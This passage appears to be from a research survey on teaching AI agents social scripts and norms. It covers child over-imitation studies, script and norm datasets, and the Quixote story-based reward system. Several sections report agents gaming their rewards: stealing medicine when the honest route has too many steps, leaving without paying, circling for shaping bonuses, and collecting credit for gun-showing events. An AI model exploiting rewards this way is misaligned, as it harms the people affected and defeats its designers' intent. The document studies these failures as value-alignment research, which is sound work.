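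Their measure of protest is also generous, since it counts commands and telling tales to the adult as well as statements about what Max should do. Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much such behavior can reveal about a child's understanding of norms. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies of games give limited evidence about how children learn norms. It adds that in natural play, children negotiate norms as they go along instead of applying fixed rules. The objection to game studies has some force for scripts, because pushing the block with a bat is part of what daxing is, whereas a customer who leaves without paying has still eaten at a restaurant.

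### Copying steps that do nothing

Children also copy useless steps themselves, a habit known as over-imitation. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, tried to prevent it by first training 63 children aged three to five to spot pointless actions. An adult would tap a plastic jar with a feather, unscrew the lid and take out a toy dinosaur, and the children earned praise for identifying the feather as "silly". The adult then took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, largely transparent puzzle object, again including a useless step, such as using a wand to pull out a bolt that held nothing shut. The adult then told the child to get the turtle out in any way they liked, and left the room.

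The children tended to copy the useless step anyway. Among another 62 children of the same age who had seen no demonstration, only a small minority performed it. After a demonstration, the odds of performing the step were 147 times as high for one of the three objects, and 22 and 5 times as high for the other two. The children who had done best in the training copied as much as the rest.

The researchers next told the children that the experiment was over and asked them, as a favor to an adult in a hurry, to check whether the turtles were back inside. Copying fell for one object but stayed well above the level among children who had seen no demonstration, and it did not reliably fall for the other two. In a further experiment, 29 new children heard an explicit warning to ignore anything "silly and extra" but copied as often as the earlier children had.

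The children didn't copy every detail. One object contained a cage that the adult needlessly rotated by an awkward handle on top. Of the children who copied the rotation, 78% found an easier way to turn the cage. They kept the event but changed how they carried it out, as people can when they follow a script.

Lyons and colleagues explain over-imitation as a mistake about causes. In their view, children automatically assume that whatever an adult does on purpose to an unfamiliar object must help to make it work. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a rival account in which the child sees a useless step as part of how the task ought to be done and expects everyone else to do it too. The difference matters for scripts because only the rival account involves a norm. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of the children copied a useless step at least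 once with familiar objects, where mistakes about causes are unlikely. Those who copied a step later rated it as more irrational than did the children who left it out. This is hard to reconcile with the causal account, at least for older children. But people can copy a step they consider silly for other reasons, such as wanting to fit in, so the finding doesn't show that the children felt obliged to copy it.

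Over-imitation, the copying of unnecessary actions, is well documented. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, zoo visitors watched a stranger open a transparent box and walk away. Most of the adults and children who then tried the box copied the useless steps, without knowing that they were in an experiment. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, a 2025 paper, reports that over-imitation appears between 18 months and three years of age and increases into adulthood. Schmidt and colleagues cite several studies of it, including one of Bushman children in the Kalahari, and *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* found that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls across cultures. The evidence on scripts and protest described here comes from a narrower range of people, mainly Stanford students and children in German daycare centers.

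Copying every step, even the useless ones, can help a learner who can't tell what each step is for. A newcomer who copies the whole routine at a pharmacy counter will sign the register even without knowing why it exists. But the newcomer will also copy the pharmacist's personal habits, and may correct people who don't follow them.

### What people mean by "normal"

Children infer what people should do from what somebody did. Adults' views about what people should do also influence their answers about what is normal. In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe (2017) asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal.

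| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Dollars cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount lay between the average and the ideal. Cheating on taxes was one of the exceptions. In a statistical model of the answers on a logarithmic scale, the average had a weight of 0.70 and the ideal 0.33, so what people do counted about twice as much as what they should do.

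Another of their experiments tested whether people blend the average and the ideal when learning about something new. The 302 participants saw 100 pictures of an invented hunting tool, the "stagnar", for one second each. The tools varied in length, and each picture came with a grade for how well that tool hunted. Participants then adjusted a picture to look like either a normal or an average stagnar. The lengths they chose as normal shifted toward both the average and the best-graded length, whereas those they chose as average did not shift toward the best-graded length, so participants could set the grades aside when asked for the average. The effect was modest, with the average and the best-graded length together explaining 15% of the variation in the answers about what was normal.

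This is a problem for anyone who builds scripts by asking how an activity normally goes, because the answers will describe behavior that is somewhat better than what people actually do but worse than what they approve of. An agent that treated the normal number of lies as acceptable would tell about eight a week. A designer can get clearer information by asking separately what most people do and what they should do.

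### What a bare sequence leaves out

The experiment with the trash bag suggests why a machine might not come to treat sequences of events as obligations, however many it is shown. The adult moved the snail shell in the same way, with the same result, whether on purpose or by accident. A program that received only a record of the movements would have identical data in both cases, so it would also need the "Oops!" to draw the distinction that the children drew. In the building-block game, likewise, Max's building was a mistake only because he had announced that he was going to play.

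A richer record would help, but a program could still predict an action without treating it as required. It might learn that customers pay before they leave and give a very low probability to a customer leaving without paying, yet treat that customer no differently from one who orders an unusual dessert. To test this, an experimenter could adapt the puppet studies by showing the program one way of doing something, having another agent reach the same result by a different route, and checking whether the program rates the second agent as wrong or merely unusual. The program should rate the second agent as less wrong if the original action was an accident. The experiments described here tested only people, who had already had years of correction and instruction.

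Language models get some of that correction and instruction from the text they learn from. They could also learn the human habit of inferring norms from sequences of actions, including its errors. A model might then require a useless step because every account of the procedure includes it.

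## How collections of scripts and norms are made and what they omit

Bower and colleagues asked students to list the steps of five activities. An agent that runs errands would need scripts for hundreds of activities, and writing them all by hand is slow. *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* (Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues, 2012) cites a simple model of restaurant behavior that took 87 rules and a game about a prom dance that took more than 5,000. Researchers have therefore looked for scripts in news reports, how-to pages, and descriptions they ask people to write. Whatever people leave out of these texts tends to be missing from the scripts.

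### Chains of events from news reports

Events that belong to the same activity often involve the same person. Chambers and Jurafsky (2008), in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, used this to find scripts in about a million newswire documents without telling their program what to look for. The program recorded every pair of verbs that had a participant in common, along with the participant's grammatical role, such as the subject of *pleaded* and the object of *convicted*. It then scored each pair of events, a and b, by their pointwise mutual information:

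pmi(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the proportion of all recorded pairs that consist of a and b, and P(a) and P(b) measure how common each event is on its own. The score is high when two events share a participant more often than their separate frequencies would predict. To extend a chain, the program scores each candidate event against every event already in the chain and adds up the scores. For the chain *X pleaded*, *X admits*, *convicted X*, it ranked *sentenced X* first, followed by *paroled X*, *fired X*, *indicted X*, *fined X* and *X denied*. Most of these events belong to a criminal case. *Fired X* belongs to a different activity, though the same person may well go through both.

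Chambers and Jurafsky tested the method by hiding one event from a news story and having the program rank about 9,000 verbs as candidates for the gap. Over 740 tests, the right verb ranked 1,160th on average, compared with 1,826th for a version that only counted verbs appearing in the same document. So a shared participant is useful evidence, but the rankings are too inaccurate to guide an agent's next action. They meant the task only for comparing methods and did not claim that people could solve it. A separate program for ordering the events correctly identified whether one event came before another 72% of the time on hand-labeled news text.

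The choice of text is a bigger problem for an agent than the ranking, because newspapers report trials and resignations but hardly ever cover everyday activities such as buying stamps.

### Lists and stories from many people

A more direct method is to ask people how an activity goes. OMICS, an early collection of common sense for household robots, was made this way. In *Learning Script Knowledge with Web Experiments*, Regneri, Koller and Pinkal (2010) also collected descriptions from volunteers over the internet. They matched the steps by lining up the descriptions with a technique biologists use to compare DNA sequences. In *DeScript*, Wanzare, Zarcone and colleagues praise the precision of the results but point out that the technique assumes a fixed order. If one baker preheats the oven before mixing the ingredients and another does so afterwards, the technique can't match both steps,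 so it splits one event into two. *Inducing Script Structure from Crowdsourced Event Descriptions via Semi-Supervised Clustering* describes a later method that allows the order to vary.

For DeScript, 320 native English speakers described 40 activities, from taking a shower to going to a funeral, and the collection has about 100 descriptions of each. Writers agreed more about some activities than others. The average overlap in wording between two descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.46 for taking a shower and 0.20 for renovating a room.

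Trained annotators then grouped the steps from 500 of these descriptions, covering ten activities, by their purpose in the activity. For example, scanning a bus pass, paying the fare and showing the driver a ticket all became the *pay* event. The annotators defined an average of 18 events per activity and discarded 10.5% of the steps, either because they appeared in only one description or because, like praying that the bus is on time, they didn't belong. This grouping works well for understanding stories, but an agent needs to distinguish showing a ticket from paying, because a ticket only counts as payment if somebody bought it.

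InScript consists of stories about particular occasions, in which annotators marked the events and participants. Zhai (2023), in *Towards Wider Coverage Script Knowledge for NLP*, explains that experts first had to list the events and participants for every activity, which made the work so expensive that InScript covers only a handful of activities. For proScript (2021), crowd workers wrote about 6,400 scripts and decided which steps had to come before others.

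Zhai also tried getting scripts from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It could produce the essential parts of a script with very little input, and a story generator that used it did better than Zhai's earlier ones, which used explicit scripts. Zhai concludes that for language applications, relying on such a model, with due caution, is more efficient than collecting scripts from scratch. People who want to check what an agent will count as normal still have a reason to collect scripts, because they can inspect a written script.

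### From stories to a plot graph

A plot graph is a script learned from many people's stories about the same activity. Its nodes are events, and its links show which events must come before others and which can't occur together. Li and colleagues paid people about 60 cents a story and asked for simple sentences with one activity each, so that a program could process them. Five invented stories about collecting a prescription show how the method works.

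| Story | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | phones ahead, goes in, hands over the prescription, pays, takes the medicine, leaves |
| 2 | calls the pharmacy, enters, gives the pharmacist the slip, picks up the pills, pays, leaves |
| 3 | enters, hands over the prescription, sits and waits, asks about side effects, pays, takes the medicine, leaves |
| 4 | walks in, hands in the slip, waits, takes the medicine, pays by card, leaves |
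| 5 | phones ahead, walks in, hands over the prescription, takes the medicine, leaves |

**Finding the events.** The program first groups sentences that describe the same event, comparing their grammar, the meanings of their words and their positions in the story. Position helps distinguish similar events, such as waiting in line for tickets and later for popcorn, as people may do on a trip to the movies. In the pharmacy stories, good clustering would find seven events: *phone*, *enter*, *hand over*, *wait*, *pay*, *take* and *leave*. If a cluster must have at least two sentences, the question about side effects is left out because only one writer mentions it.

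**Testing the order.** Next, the program takes each pair of events and counts the stories that mention both. If there are n such stories and k of them put a before b, the confidence that a comes first is

confidence = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = 1 to i = k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i stories out of n. The formula compares the count with what a fair coin would produce. Li and colleagues found that a threshold of about 0.7 worked well. All five stories put *enter* before *leave*, which gives 31/32, or 0.97. Both people who waited did so before paying, which gives 3/4, just enough to count. Four stories mention both *pay* and *take*, and they split evenly, so the confidence is 10/16, or 0.63, in either direction, and the program leaves the two events unordered. The result is *phone* ≺ *enter* ≺ *hand over* ≺ *wait*, then *pay* and *take* in either order, then *leave*.

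With real stories, such a high threshold rejects some correct orderings. The program therefore restores a rejected link if doing so brings the distances between events in the graph closer to the average distances in the stories.

**Marking alternatives.** The fast-food graph in *Crowdsourcing Narrative Intelligence* allowed a customer to drive up to the window and also sit down inside. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl (2012), in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*, dealt with this problem by measuring the mutual information between events, which is how much the presence or absence of one reveals about the other:

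MI = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum covers the four combinations of each event being present or absent. The program treats two events as mutually exclusive if their mutual information is above a threshold and the presence of one predicts the absence of the other. In the pharmacy stories, three customers phone and the other two wait. The mutual information (with natural logarithms) is therefore 0.6 log(1/0.6) + 0.4 log(1/0.4), or 0.67, and the program makes the two events exclusive.

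This creates a contradiction. *Phone* comes before *wait*, so nobody could wait without phoning first, but phoning rules out waiting. The program resolves it by making both events optional. The finished graph allows six sequences, because a customer may phone, wait or do neither, and may then pay and take the medicine in either order. Story 5 is not one of the six because its writer left out the payment. The other four writers included it, so the graph requires *pay* before *leave*.

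The missing payment can still cause a mistake. The only customer who doesn't pay is one who phoned ahead, so *phone* and *pay* have a mutual information of 0.12. Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 for 60 stories about a bank robbery. At that threshold, the program would also make *phone* and *pay* exclusive, and a customer who phoned ahead could take the medicine and leave without paying. A threshold of 0.5 prevents the mistake here, and more stories make it less likely. The bank robbery graph contained a doubtful exclusion of this kind, between the robber demanding money and the teller giving him the bag.

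### How good the graphs are

After the researchers corrected the clusters by hand, the 60 bank robbery stories produced a graph with 31 events and at least 149,148 permitted sequences. Automatic clustering of these stories had a purity of 80%, meaning that 80% of the sentences matched the most common event in their cluster. Another 68 stories, about a date at a movie theater, used more varied language, and purity was 72%.

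Li and colleagues also checked the order of events in the movie-date graph, which was again built from hand-made clusters. They asked 144 crowd workers which of two events from the graph was more likely to come first, and workers could answer that they couldn't tell.

| Pairs of events | Workers' answers that agreed with the graph |
|---|---|
| All 59 pairs | 53% |
| 30 pairs that the graph puts in order | 70% |
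| 29 pairs that the graph leaves unordered | 28% |

Guessing among the three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. The graph is fairly reliable when it requires an order, but less so when it leaves the order open. The question may have lowered the last figure, since people can think one order more likely and still accept the other. But some links were missing, and an agent that relied on the graph might do things in an order that people find odd.

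*Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* (2013) reports a more encouraging test, in which stories generated from such graphs on a previously unknown topic were comparable in quality to simple stories written by untrained people. The graphs therefore seem to capture how an activity usually goes well enough to produce believable stories, but nothing in the bank robbery graph marks robbery as wrong.

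### Procedures from how-to pages

How-to pages cover far more activities than paid writers have described. By 2010, researchers were extracting procedures from wikiHow and eHow. Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues objected in *Automatically Learning to Tell Stories about Social Situations from the Crowd* that these sites lacked very common situations and used language too complex for programs of the time. Language models have largely removed the problem of complex language.

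The largest effort of this kind described here is by Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, who started with 980,000 web pages that an automatic classifier had labeled as tutorials, spread evenly over 14 topics, including food, law, health and religion. Their pipeline has five stages, and the language model GPT-4.1 does all the work except the simple checks in the second:

1. The model decides whether a page contains a procedure and, if so, extracts the goal and the ordered steps.
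2. Simple checks remove procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, and those that keep repeating the same phrases.
3. The model removes procedures that depend on a particular company, person or product, involve operating a website or app, are pure calculation or open-ended creative work, have no real order, or make no sense.
4. The model rewrites each goal to be more specific and lists the resources that the steps mention.
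5. The model makes a final check for anything invalid.

The collection contains 351,162 procedures from 189,000 websites and cost $5,717 to produce. The researchers set aside 7,000 of the procedures, 500 per topic, to test language models.

Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each of those 7,000 procedures would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%. This is weak evidence of quality because the same model had extracted and filtered the procedures. In a separate check, three human annotators judged whether each of 200 procedures written by language models contained a critical failure, meaning a flaw serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.593, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It had been only 0.273 in early pilots, because many annotators either treated every difference from the original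 as critical or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. A smaller model trained to make these judgments, which was also used as a reward in training, matched the majority of the annotators 80.5% of the time.

A critical failure mostly concerns whether the procedure works, rather than whether other people would accept it. In one example from the collection, someone selling a share of a jointly owned apartment has to notify the co-owners and then wait 30 days in case any of them want to buy it. A model's version omitted the wait, which counted as a critical failure because the goal explicitly includes following the required legal procedure. By contrast, if the goal were only to eat a meal at a restaurant, someone could achieve it and still leave without paying.

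The filters also determine what an agent can learn from the collection. Removing procedures without a clear order favors strong scripts over weak ones, such as the one for a birthday party. Removing procedures that depend on a particular organization excludes its house rules, such as a clinic's requirement that patients check in at a separate desk.

### Collections that state norms

Other collections record what people approve of instead of what happens next. Social Chemistry 101 (2020) has 292,000 short rules that crowd workers wrote about everyday situations, many of them taken from online forums and an advice column. Moral Stories (2021) has 12,000 seven-sentence stories, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable way of pursuing the same aim. NormBank (2023) has 155,000 entries that label a behavior as expected, okay or unexpected in a given setting and under given conditions. The entries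 below are invented but follow the format of each collection.

| Collection | Entry about a pharmacy |
|---|---|
| DeScript | Enter. Hand over the prescription. Wait. Pay. Take the medicine. Leave. |
| Social Chemistry 101 | *Situation:* walking past the queue to the counter. *Rule:* It is rude to jump the queue. *Labels:* bad, legal, most people agree. |
| Moral Stories | *Norm:* You shouldn't take things without paying. *Situation:* Dana's medicine is on the counter and the queue is long. *Intention:* Dana wants the medicine. *Moral action:* Dana queues and pays. *Consequence:* Dana gets home late with the medicine. *Immoral action:* Dana grabs the box and walks out. *Consequence:* The pharmacist has to cover the loss. |
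| NormBank | *Setting:* pharmacy. *Behavior:* go behind the counter. *Role:* customer. *Label:* unexpected. With the role changed to pharmacist, the label becomes expected. |

The labels add information that a bare sequence lacks. The Moral Stories entry describes the shortcut an agent might find and marks it as wrong, whereas the DeScript entry describes only the proper route, with no mention of theft. The labels in Social Chemistry 101 distinguish rude behavior from illegal behavior, so a designer could have an agent treat the two differently.

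The same action can be right for one person and wrong for another, depending on their roles and the setting. An agent could look up the NormBank entries that match its own role and surroundings, but a further condition can reverse a label. For example, a customer normally shouldn't go behind the counter, but may do so if there is a fire and the only exit is there. The label "expected" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to what people usually do (a descriptive norm) or what they think others should do (an injunctive norm).

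Collections of norms mostly leave out the order of events. An agent can't learn from the rule about queue-jumping whether a customer pays before or after the pharmacist hands over the medicine. For a complete errand, a designer would probably want both a script to supply the steps and stated norms to rule out shortcuts.

### Obvious steps

People don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen, a tendency known as reporting bias, and they often skip steps that readers can fill in. Asking for every step helps only somewhat. People describing a restaurant visit tend to mention either finding a table or sitting down, but not both, and instructions that warn against this omission have had little effect.

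DeScript gives some idea of how common such gaps are. Crowd workers compared pairs of descriptions and linked selected steps in one to the matching steps in the other or, if a step wasn't mentioned, to the place where it would normally occur. Of the 31,125 links, 9,508 (31%) marked unmentioned steps. The true rate of omission is probably different, because the researchers chose many steps that were hard to match.

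Collecting more descriptions recovers steps that only some writers mention. If one writer in 20 mentions a step, and they write independently, the chance that every description omits it is 77% with five descriptions and about 0.6% with 100. But a program then has to work out why a step is rarely mentioned. Kissing appeared in about 10% of the movie-date stories because it is optional, while a necessary step might appear just as rarely because everybody takes it for granted.

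### Prohibitions and emergencies

An action that never appears in the stories may be forbidden, pointless or too obvious to mention, and the script alone isn't enough to tell which. When a forbidden action appears, a frequency threshold may exclude it like any other rare event. In one of the movie-date stories, Sally slaps John, and the program left the slap out of the graph because so few sentences mentioned it.

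Collections of norms cover prohibitions better than collections of scripts do, but mainly those that somebody has had reason to state. People ask advice columns about noisy neighbors and awkward weddings, but seldom about whether a customer may read the labels on other patients' prescriptions, so a collection based on advice columns could easily miss that norm.

Emergencies are rare in the descriptions because they are rare in life. Suppose a customer collapses during one pharmacy visit in 1,000. If 100 people each described a random real visit, the chance that any of them would mention a collapse would be about 10%. The actual chance is lower because the instructions ask for a typical visit. A single mention wouldn't be enough anyway, since the bank robbery graph included only events described in at least four similar sentences. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method has trouble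 with uncommon variations. They suggest asking people specifically how an activity can depart from its usual course, and collecting stories from experts about special situations such as submarine accidents.

Designers can also give a known problem its own script, though the agent still has to recognize when to switch to it. DeScript has a script for sending food back in a restaurant. Similarly, some how-to pages explain how to help a person who has collapsed.

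### Who contributes

The contributors to these collections are a narrow group. All the contributors to DeScript were native English speakers on one crowdwork website, and the steps they listed may differ from those that people elsewhere expect. About half of the fast-food stories that Li and colleagues collected involved a drive-through, a poor default for a city where few customers have cars.

Mining the web adds contributors but does not make them representative. In the religion category of How2Everything, the most common source is the website of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, with 610 procedures, followed by that of the Unitarian Universalist Association, with 146. These procedures are a small part of the whole collection, but an agent asked to help at a Hindu wedding or a Muslim funeral would probably find less guidance in it.

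## Simulated agents rewarded for following stories

The restaurant agent in the earlier example left without paying because that took one fewer step. In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed rewarding agents for doing what the characters in stories do. They and their colleagues tried this in simulated worlds small enough that one can trace why an agent bought medicine under one reward and stole it under another.

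### Stories in place of a user manual

Riedl and Harrison (2016), in *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*, define value alignment as the property of an agent that can only pursue goals beneficial to humans. Programmers can't list every harmful behavior in advance, so Riedl and Harrison argue that agents should learn values instead. They hypothesize that an AI that can read and understand stories can learn the tacit values of the culture that produced them.

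In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) calls the wider aim machine enculturation, which means instilling norms, customs, values and etiquette in computers. In a perfect world, he writes, humanity would come with a user manual that computers could scan. He proposes stories as a substitute because their characters demonstrate appropriate behavior in situations ranging from eating at a restaurant to saving the world. He told Science Friday in 2016 that writers can hardly help giving their protagonists the values they cherish, and described a long-term vision of feeding a whole culture's stories into a computer that would work out the values.

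Stories have a practical advantage over demonstrations because a storyteller doesn't need to know the agent's surroundings or be able to act out the task. Stories can also state what a character is thinking, which a record of movements omits. But Riedl admits that stories pose difficulties, since writers skip the obvious, favor the unusual, jump backward and forward in time, and mention actions that an agent can't perform.

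The working system was much more modest than the vision and learned from simple stories about one typical activity at a time. A Georgia Tech press release (2016) called it a "primitive first step" toward moral reasoning, best suited to robots with a limited purpose.

### How Quixote turns stories into rewards

*Learning from Stories*, by Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl, describes a system called Quixote. It first cleans the stories with the method used to build plot graphs, which produces a set of acceptable sequences of events.

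Quixote then merges these sequences into a trajectory tree, in which each path from the root to a leaf is one acceptable sequence. To add a sequence, the program starts at the root and takes the events in order. For each event, it moves to the matching child of the current node, first adding that child if there isn't one.

The plot graph worked out earlier for collecting a prescription permits six sequences, with 34 steps in total. Many of the sequences start with the same steps, so the tree needs only 24 nodes besides the root. The tree also has separate nodes for the same step when the steps before it differ. After handing over the prescription, any customer can pay or take the medicine next, but only a customer who didn't phone ahead can wait.

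The next step, event matching, is to decide which of the agent's actions count as which story events. A person can do this, or a program can compare the wording of events and actions. Some events will match no action, because the storytellers didn't know what the agent could do.

The agent earns a reward for each action that moves it to a child of its current node in the tree. The reward is a base value multiplied by the event's importance, which is the proportion of the original stories that contain it. For example, if the base value is 10 and four stories in five mention paying, the agent earns 8 points for paying. The agent loses a point for every other action. A necessary step will earn little if most storytellers consider it too obvious to mention.

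Finally, the agent trains with a standard method called Q-learning. For each state s and action a, it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes that action and behaves as well as possible afterwards. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ sets how much weight future rewards get. The agent tries many random actions early in training and fewer later.

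The agent works out for itself how to get from one event to the next, such as which route to take across town to the pharmacy. It doesn't have to reproduce any particular story. The designers treat the stories as defining a range of acceptable behavior, within which the agent can choose whatever suits its environment.

### Why repeating a step stops paying

Stories often mention repeatable actions, and rewarding these can cause the same problem as the restaurant agent's endless payments in small change. If an agent always earned 10 points for entering the pharmacy and lost 1 for leaving, it could walk in and out forever and never collect the prescription.

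The tree prevents this because the agent's state includes its position in the tree. The first time the agent enters the pharmacy, it earns its reward and moves to the *enter* node. The only child of that node is *hand over*, so if the agent leaves and re-enters, it stays at the same node and loses a point for each action. Every path also ends at a leaf, which limits the total reward an agent can earn from the story.

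The agent has to learn what to do in each location for each position in the tree, so the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes. Harrison and colleagues accept this larger learning problem because training happens in advance and only once for each environment.

### A safer kind of bonus that would not stop theft

Long before Quixote, researchers had used bonus rewards to guide learning, a practice called reward shaping, and had seen it go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The agent was rewarded for riding toward the goal but not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

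Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a bonus is safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from s to s′ equal to

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises toward the goal, the bicycle gains points by approaching and loses the same number by retreating, so a full circle earns nothing (when γ is 1). Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is best. The reason is that the best achievable values with and without the bonus satisfy

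Q*(s, a) with bonus = Q*(s, a) without bonus − Φ(s)

The term Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, so the ranking of the actions does not change. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that a bonus of any other form can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

This guarantee is useful when the original reward already describes what people want. In another of Klassen's examples, an agent must collect numbered flags in order before reaching a goal, and the potential rises with each flag it collects. The task already requires that order, so the bonus only has to help the agent learn faster.

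An agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home does best by stealing it, and a potential-based bonus would not change that. Suppose the potential is 10 points for each story event completed so far and returns to zero when the errand ends. An honest customer who completes five events gains 50 points along the way and loses 50 at the end, while a thief who completes three gains 30 and loses 30. The bonus adds nothing to either total, so stealing is still the best policy because it is the shorter route.

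Quixote lets the agent keep the points it earns for following the story, so it can make buying better than stealing. This gives up the guarantee, and the result depends on the size of the rewards.

### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, tested the idea in Pharmacy World, a grid containing a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home a strong or a weak drug, preferably the strong one. Buying the weak drug requires only money from the bank. Buying the strong drug also requires a prescription from the clinic or the doctor, and an examination at either place fails to produce one a quarter of the time. The agent can also steal what it needs.

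For this experiment, the researchers drew a plot graph by hand and generated 213 stories from it instead of collecting stories from the public. The stories gave a trajectory tree of 827 nodes. The researchers also matched events to actions by hand. For each event, the agent earned 10 points multiplied by the event's importance, and it lost 1 point for every other step. Training lasted 200,000 attempts.

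The trained agent went to the clinic, then the bank, then the pharmacy, where it bought the strong drug. If the clinic's examination failed, it still went to the bank next and then tried the doctor. If that failed too, it bought the weak drug. All three were among the acceptable routes. The researchers had included the weak drug to let an agent without a prescription finish honestly, so this experiment never made it impossible to follow the script.

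Harrison and colleagues then showed people replays of the agents and asked which of two seemed more humanlike. The comparison agents were one rewarded only for bringing a drug home and one that copied what the majority of three human players had done in the same situation. In all, 83 people made 199 comparisons.

| Result of the examinations | Quixote against the goal-only agent (Quixote / goal-only / equal) | Quixote against the human-based agent (Quixote / human-based / equal) |
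|---|---|---|
| First one succeeds | 23 / 2 / 7 | 3 / 9 / 21 |
| First one fails | 28 / 10 / 4 | 3 / 13 / 9 |
| Both fail | 23 / 8 / 3 | 8 / 20 / 5 |

Quixote won 74 of the 108 comparisons with the goal-only agent. It lost to the human-based agent whenever an examination failed, and Harrison and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while Quixote went to the bank between attempts because that was more efficient. The stories allowed either order, so the reward did not favor the human one.

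The ratings are also noisy. When the first examination succeeded, Quixote and the human-based agent behaved identically, yet 12 of the 33 raters thought one of them was more humanlike. Raters judged how much the agents resembled people, not whether their behavior was acceptable, so they could rate an agent that stole medicine as humanlike.

### When stealing wins

The most informative tests used deliberately damaged scripts. In one, Harrison and colleagues removed a single event from the tree and trained a new agent, to simulate a failure of event matching to find any action for that event. The agent still behaved acceptably after most removals, but it stole when the missing event was *withdraw money*, *buy strong drugs* or *buy weak drugs*.

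In each of these cases, the agent can get the same object honestly, by first asking a bank teller or pharmacist, or by stealing it, which skips that step. Without the reward for the honest way, only the number of steps matters.

Another test used an automatic matcher, which compared the wording of events and actions and accepted every pair above a similarity threshold. Some of its mistakes were harmless. For example, it matched *go to pharmacy* to both going inside and going outside, but the agent can never do both at once. A worse mistake was matching *buy strong drugs* to both purchasing the drugs and picking them up, which amounts to theft if the agent hasn't asked for them. As a result, the agent stole unless the reward for purchasing was high enough to make up for the extra step.

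A simplified example with invented numbers shows how close these cases are. An agent in the pharmacy with its money can either ask for the drug, buy it and go home, or just pick it up and go home. Each matched event earns 10 points, and every other step, including asking, loses 1.

| State of the script | Ask, purchase, go home | Pick up, go home |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −1 + 10 + 10 = 19 | −1 − 1 = −2 |
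| *Buy* is missing | −1 − 1 + 10 = 8 | −1 + 10 = 9 |
| *Buy* also matches picking up | −1 + 10 + 10 = 19 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

With a complete script, the thief earns nothing for picking up the drug. It also earns nothing for going home, because *go home* comes after *buy* in the tree and the thief never reaches *buy*. In the other two cases, the thief wins by one point, which is the penalty for asking.

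Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting the reward by the matcher's confidence, so that the agent receives more reward for purchasing than for picking up. In this example, the similarity score for purchasing would have to exceed the score for picking up by more than 0.1. That margin is hard to reach for a matcher that works from wording alone, because *pick up* is an ordinary way to describe collecting a prescription.

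Even a complete and perfectly matched script can fail to prevent stealing if the honest route takes too many steps. If the agent also had to queue for 22 steps before purchasing, the honest route would earn −3, while stealing would still earn −2. A designer could raise the rewards, but would have to know roughly how long the longest queue might be.

### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, a separate paper with almost the same title, used 60 accounts of a bank robbery written by crowd workers, which Li and colleagues had earlier turned into a plot graph. The simulation, Robbery World, has a robber named John, a teller named Sally, and the police. There are 97 possible actions, and a single policy chooses what all the characters do.

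Simple rewards led to odd versions of the robbery. When the reward was for reaching any ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken the money. When the reward was for John leaving with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the cash and left without dealing with Sally.

Cleaning the stories gave about 350,000 sequences, mostly small variations in order. To match them to actions, Quixote turned each sentence and each action label into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then averaged the similarity between the action's label A and the sentences e that describe an event E:

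sim(E, A) = (1 / n) Σ cos(e, A)

Here n is the number of sentences in the event's cluster, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Quixote accepted a match if the average exceeded a threshold, and deleted any event that matched no action. The agent earned 2 points times the similarity for each matched action and lost 1 point for every other action.

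| Matching threshold | Sequences left | Nodes in the tree | What the trained characters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | Acted out a robbery in which the police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Behaved much as they did with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Earned credit for many different events by having John show Sally the gun |

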